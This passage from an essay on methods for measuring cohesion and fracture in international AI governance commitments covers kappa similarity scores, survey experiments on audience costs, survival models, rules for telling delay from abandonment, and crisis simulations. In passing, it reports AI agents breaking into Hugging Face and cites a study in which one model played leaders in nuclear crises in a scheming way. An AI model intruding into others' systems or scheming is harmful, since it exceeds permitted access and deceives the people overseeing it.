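*S*, a measure of how similar two states' alliances are, runs from −1 to 1. Most pairs of countries have no alliance with each other, and *S* counts every alliance that two states both lack as a similarity. As a result, Britain's interests on *S* appear closer to China's than to those of the US throughout the Cold War.

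The remedy is to compare the agreement between two states with the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often each of them acts. One such measure is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If one government signs two of 20 AI declarations and another signs two different ones, they make the same choice on 16 of the 20. *S* is then 0.6, which suggests quite similar positions. But if each government signed a random tenth of the texts, they would match 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or −0.11. The two governments agree slightly less than chance would predict, which better describes a pair that has never signed the same text. Scott's pi, which Häge also recommends, works the same way but assumes that both states are equally inclined to sign.

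Six real texts show the uses and limits of this method for AI: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris Statement, the military text from Spain, the New Delhi Declaration and the Call for Control. The US and Britain made the same choice on five of them (kappa 0.67), the US and China on four (kappa 0.33), and Britain and China on three (kappa 0).

The ranking is plausible, but the numbers are poor evidence for it. If the US had signed one more text, the one from Spain, its kappa with Britain would have been 1 and its kappa with China 0. The measure also counts the American and British refusals to sign in Paris as agreement, though the two governments had nearly opposite complaints. *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* provides Häge's corrected scores for download, but its UN votes stop in 2015, so anyone studying frontier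 AI would have to calculate new scores.

Comparing what governments have written avoids the problem of unexplained refusals. Language models can do this quickly, but the scores depend on which model is used. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had five models rate how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on a list of activities. The ratings were high on average for international cooperation and low for labelling AI-generated content, where they also varied a lot between models. To measure whether a government's position has shifted between two years, researchers should therefore have the same models rate both years' texts and have people check a sample.

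### How unequal are the costs?

Survey experiments can measure the support a government loses by keeping or breaking a commitment in the same unit, percentage points. Researchers would randomly divide respondents in each member country into three groups. The first would read that the government is carrying out a testing rule that delays new models, the second that it has no such rule, and the third that it promised the rule and then dropped it. The difference in the government's approval between the first and second groups would measure the support lost by keeping the commitment. The difference between the second and third would measure the audience cost, which is the support lost by breaking it.

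Sampling error makes countries look more different than they are. With 1,000 people in each group and approval near 50%, the estimated cost has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the true cost is 4 points in every country, the estimates will still have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so cost dispersion will come out at around 0.56 when it is really zero. With 5,000 people in each group, it would come out at about 0.25. Researchers can subtract the variation expected from sampling, but only if the sample sizes and standard errors have been published.

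The ratio of standard deviation to average can also become meaningless if the rule is popular. A government that gains support by keeping the rule has a negative loss of support, so the average loss across countries may be close to zero. In that case the standard deviation alone is the better figure.

Surveys miss pressure from companies. Lobbying records can help, but mainly within one country, because disclosure rules differ so much between countries. An American researcher could check whether AI companies' quarterly lobbying spending rose after a government proposed a rule, and compare the rise with earlier quarters. Sector exposure, the share of investment, output or jobs in companies that the rule would cover, is more practical for comparing countries. But it misses ownership across borders, such as SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, and doesn't distinguish industries that welcome a rule from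 those that fight it.

Rough ratings can show which government is most exposed, but not how unequal the group is, because dispersion depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. If the earlier ratings for a testing rule, from high for the US to low for Canada, become 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, cost dispersion is 0.47. If the American cost is really 10, the ranking stays the same but dispersion rises to 0.85.

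### A study of shocks

Before the shock, researchers would have to record every member's costs, compliance and position on a fixed date, and publish this baseline with the definitions they plan to use. Measuring costs afterwards would be misleading, because companies lobby harder once they know a government is wavering, and a government that has left has an incentive to exaggerate the costs. The G7 scores end on 1 June 2026, six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they can serve as a baseline, but only for promises that the break-in hardly affected.

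A comparison group shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose agreement on testing frontier models falls from 0.85 to 0.55 in the year after an incident. Over the same period, agreement among the same governments on an unrelated digital commitment falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The estimated effect of the incident is the difference between the two falls:

(0.55 − 0.85) − (0.75 − 0.85) = −0.20

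This comparison assumes that the two commitments would have followed the same course without the incident. Researchers can check whether they did so before the incident, but not whether they would have continued to. It also assumes that the incident did not affect the comparison group, which is a difficult assumption to meet with AI because an alarming incident could affect cooperation on cybersecurity, chips and research at once. Comparing commitments with different exposure to the incident is probably more realistic than looking for one with no exposure.

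*Survival analysis* deals with timing. It estimates the rate at which members leave or break a commitment, counting in each period only those that have not yet done so. It also makes proper use of governments that are still complying when the data end. A member that has kept a promise for two years counts as two years without a breach, and the researcher needn't assume anything about the third. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used the method for whole organizations, and for the members of a group the model could be:

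exit rate = usual rate × exp(*a* × cost + *b* × dispersion + *c* × shock + *d* × dispersion × shock)

Here *cost* is the member's own cost, *dispersion* is how unequal the group's costs were at the baseline, and *shock* is 1 after the event and 0 before it. If unequal costs make a group fragile under pressure, *d* should be above zero. If *d* were 0.7, for example, a group with a dispersion of 1 would have about twice the exit rate after a shock as it would if dispersion had no extra effect in a crisis. The model must also include the member's own cost, because otherwise exits that happened only because some governments had high costs could look like an effect of inequality.

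Exit and breach should have separate models, since the pressures behind them may differ. Dilution should also be treated separately, because it changes the duty for every member on the same day. The EU's Omnibus, for example, makes more sense as one event for the group than as 27 breaches, and leaving it out would hide the most important change to the AI Act so far.

### When is a delay an abandonment?

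A study that ends soon after a postponement cannot wait to see whether the duty ever takes effect, so it needs a rule. One possibility is to count a postponement as a delay if it meets three conditions:

- The members have set a new fixed date.
- The content of the duty stays the same.
- All postponements together come to less than two years.

A duty counts as abandoned if its deadline passes and nobody sets a new one, or if the total delay exceeds two years. Researchers separately record any change that weakens the duty's content.

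Under this rule, the EU's carbon price on household fuels counts as delayed, because governments postponed it by one year. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed by 16 months, also count as delayed, although the changes to the Act's rules on staff training and machinery count as weakening. If governments postponed the high-risk duties again by more than eight months, those duties would count as abandoned.

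The result is worse for the Seoul thresholds. Under the rule, the joint task counts as abandoned, because the 2025 Paris summit passed without the joint proposals that ministers had planned and its text set no new date. One could object that ministers had only stated an aim, so they had less of a commitment to abandon.

The two-year limit on postponement is arbitrary. With a one-year limit, the AI Act's postponed duties would already count as abandoned. A careful study would repeat its calculations with several limits and report whether the result changes. It would also set a minimum duration for the fall in cohesion, because a government that misses one meeting and attends the next hasn't caused a fracture.

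### Why one shock and ten members are not enough

Suppose three of a commitment's ten members leave after an incident, and they are the three with the highest costs. There are 120 ways to choose three members out of ten, so the chance of this at random is below 1%. That looks like strong evidence that high costs make governments leave.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation treats the three exits as separate decisions, when the governments may have acted together, as four defence ministers did when they jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention. Members with high costs may also share another trait, such as a large technology industry, a nationalist leader or close ties to Washington, and ten members are too few to separate these effects. If the US is the only member to leave, anything unusual about the US explains its exit as well as high costs would.

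We can't learn from a single group whether more equal costs would have helped it survive, because its ten members' costs give only one level of dispersion. The effect of a single shock is also hard to isolate when other events happen around the same time. An Anthropic researcher's public warning, the G20's endorsement of light regulation and an open quarrel between the US and its partners all followed the Hugging Face break-in within about ten weeks, so any of these events could have caused a change in a government's position that autumn.

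If 40% of unequal groups fracture after a shock, compared with 20% of equal groups, a study would need roughly 80 shocks to groups of each kind, or 160 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Governments have made only about a dozen notable joint commitments on AI since 2023, and few have faced a shock that clearly increased the burden on members.

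### Adding cases from other policy areas

Adding cases from trade, climate, tax, sanctions and arms control would provide more data, but it assumes that unequal costs work in roughly the same way in every field. A statistical model can relax this assumption by estimating a separate effect for each field and treating those effects as variations around a common average. With very few AI cases, however, the model would base its estimate for AI mostly on data from other fields, such as trade and climate.

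AI may differ from the fields these cases come from, because one or two countries contain most of the developers and the technology may change more in a year than a fishery or a tariff does in a decade. One way to test whether patterns carry over to a new field is to leave each field out in turn and predict its fractures from the rest. If trade, climate and tax cases can't predict what happened in arms control, they probably can't predict what will happen with AI either.

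Pooling data from different agreements also requires shocks of comparable size, and a political penalty of 3 has to mean the same in a tax agreement as in an AI agreement. Percentage points of public support come closest to a common unit, but for most past agreements, no one ran survey experiments before the shock.

The choice of cases may bias the results more than any of these problems. Refugee quotas, landmines and sanctions on Russia are familiar because governments quarrelled over them in public. A collection of famous cases contains too many fractures and too few agreements that survived a shock unnoticed. Researchers should first draw a random sample of agreements, as Koremenos did for her work on fixed terms, then look for shocks to each one, and only then check whether the group held together.

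### Simulations and forecasts

Simulation exercises can create variation that the historical record lacks. A researcher could run the same AI incident 40 times with groups of former officials, randomly assigning half the groups equal costs and half unequal costs with the same average. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in how often the groups break up would show that the division of costs caused it, at least within the game. But the former officials do not have to face voters or donors, so the game can test the bargaining better than the domestic pressure behind it.

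Language models are cheaper than human players, but so far not very reliable. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) describes the results of early crisis simulations with them as mixed. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models from three companies played leaders in nuclear crises and differed systematically. Claude's handling of escalation resembled sophisticated human behaviour, GPT's play was too optimistic, and Gemini's was scheming. If a group of simulated governments splits when one model plays them and stays together when another does, the result is better evidence about the models than about governments. Replaying past crises is a poor check, because the models' training data probably includes how those crises ended.

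An advantage of forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. A useful question has a date and a clear answer, for example whether the American institute will contribute to the network's next joint guidance by the end of 2027. Forecasts are usually scored with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an American exit happened, someone who had given it a 10% chance would score 0.81, and someone who had given it 60% would score 0.16.

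Forecasters can also estimate the effect of a shock before it occurs. If they give a 20% chance that a country will exit after a serious incident and an 8% chance without one, they expect the incident to raise the chance of exit by 12 percentage points. Only one of the two forecasts can be tested, however, because the incident either happens or doesn't. Forecasters may also share a mistaken theory, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that unequal burdens matter.

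Software can make similar predictions from past records. Rapson and Kirton (2024) describe free online simulators that estimate how well members will comply with G7 and G20 commitments, so that leaders can focus on important commitments that are at risk. The simulators could help a summit host draft a promise on AI. But past compliance scores come mostly from promises that were easy for governments to keep, so a simulator based on them may overestimate compliance with a rule that could delay an American company's next model.
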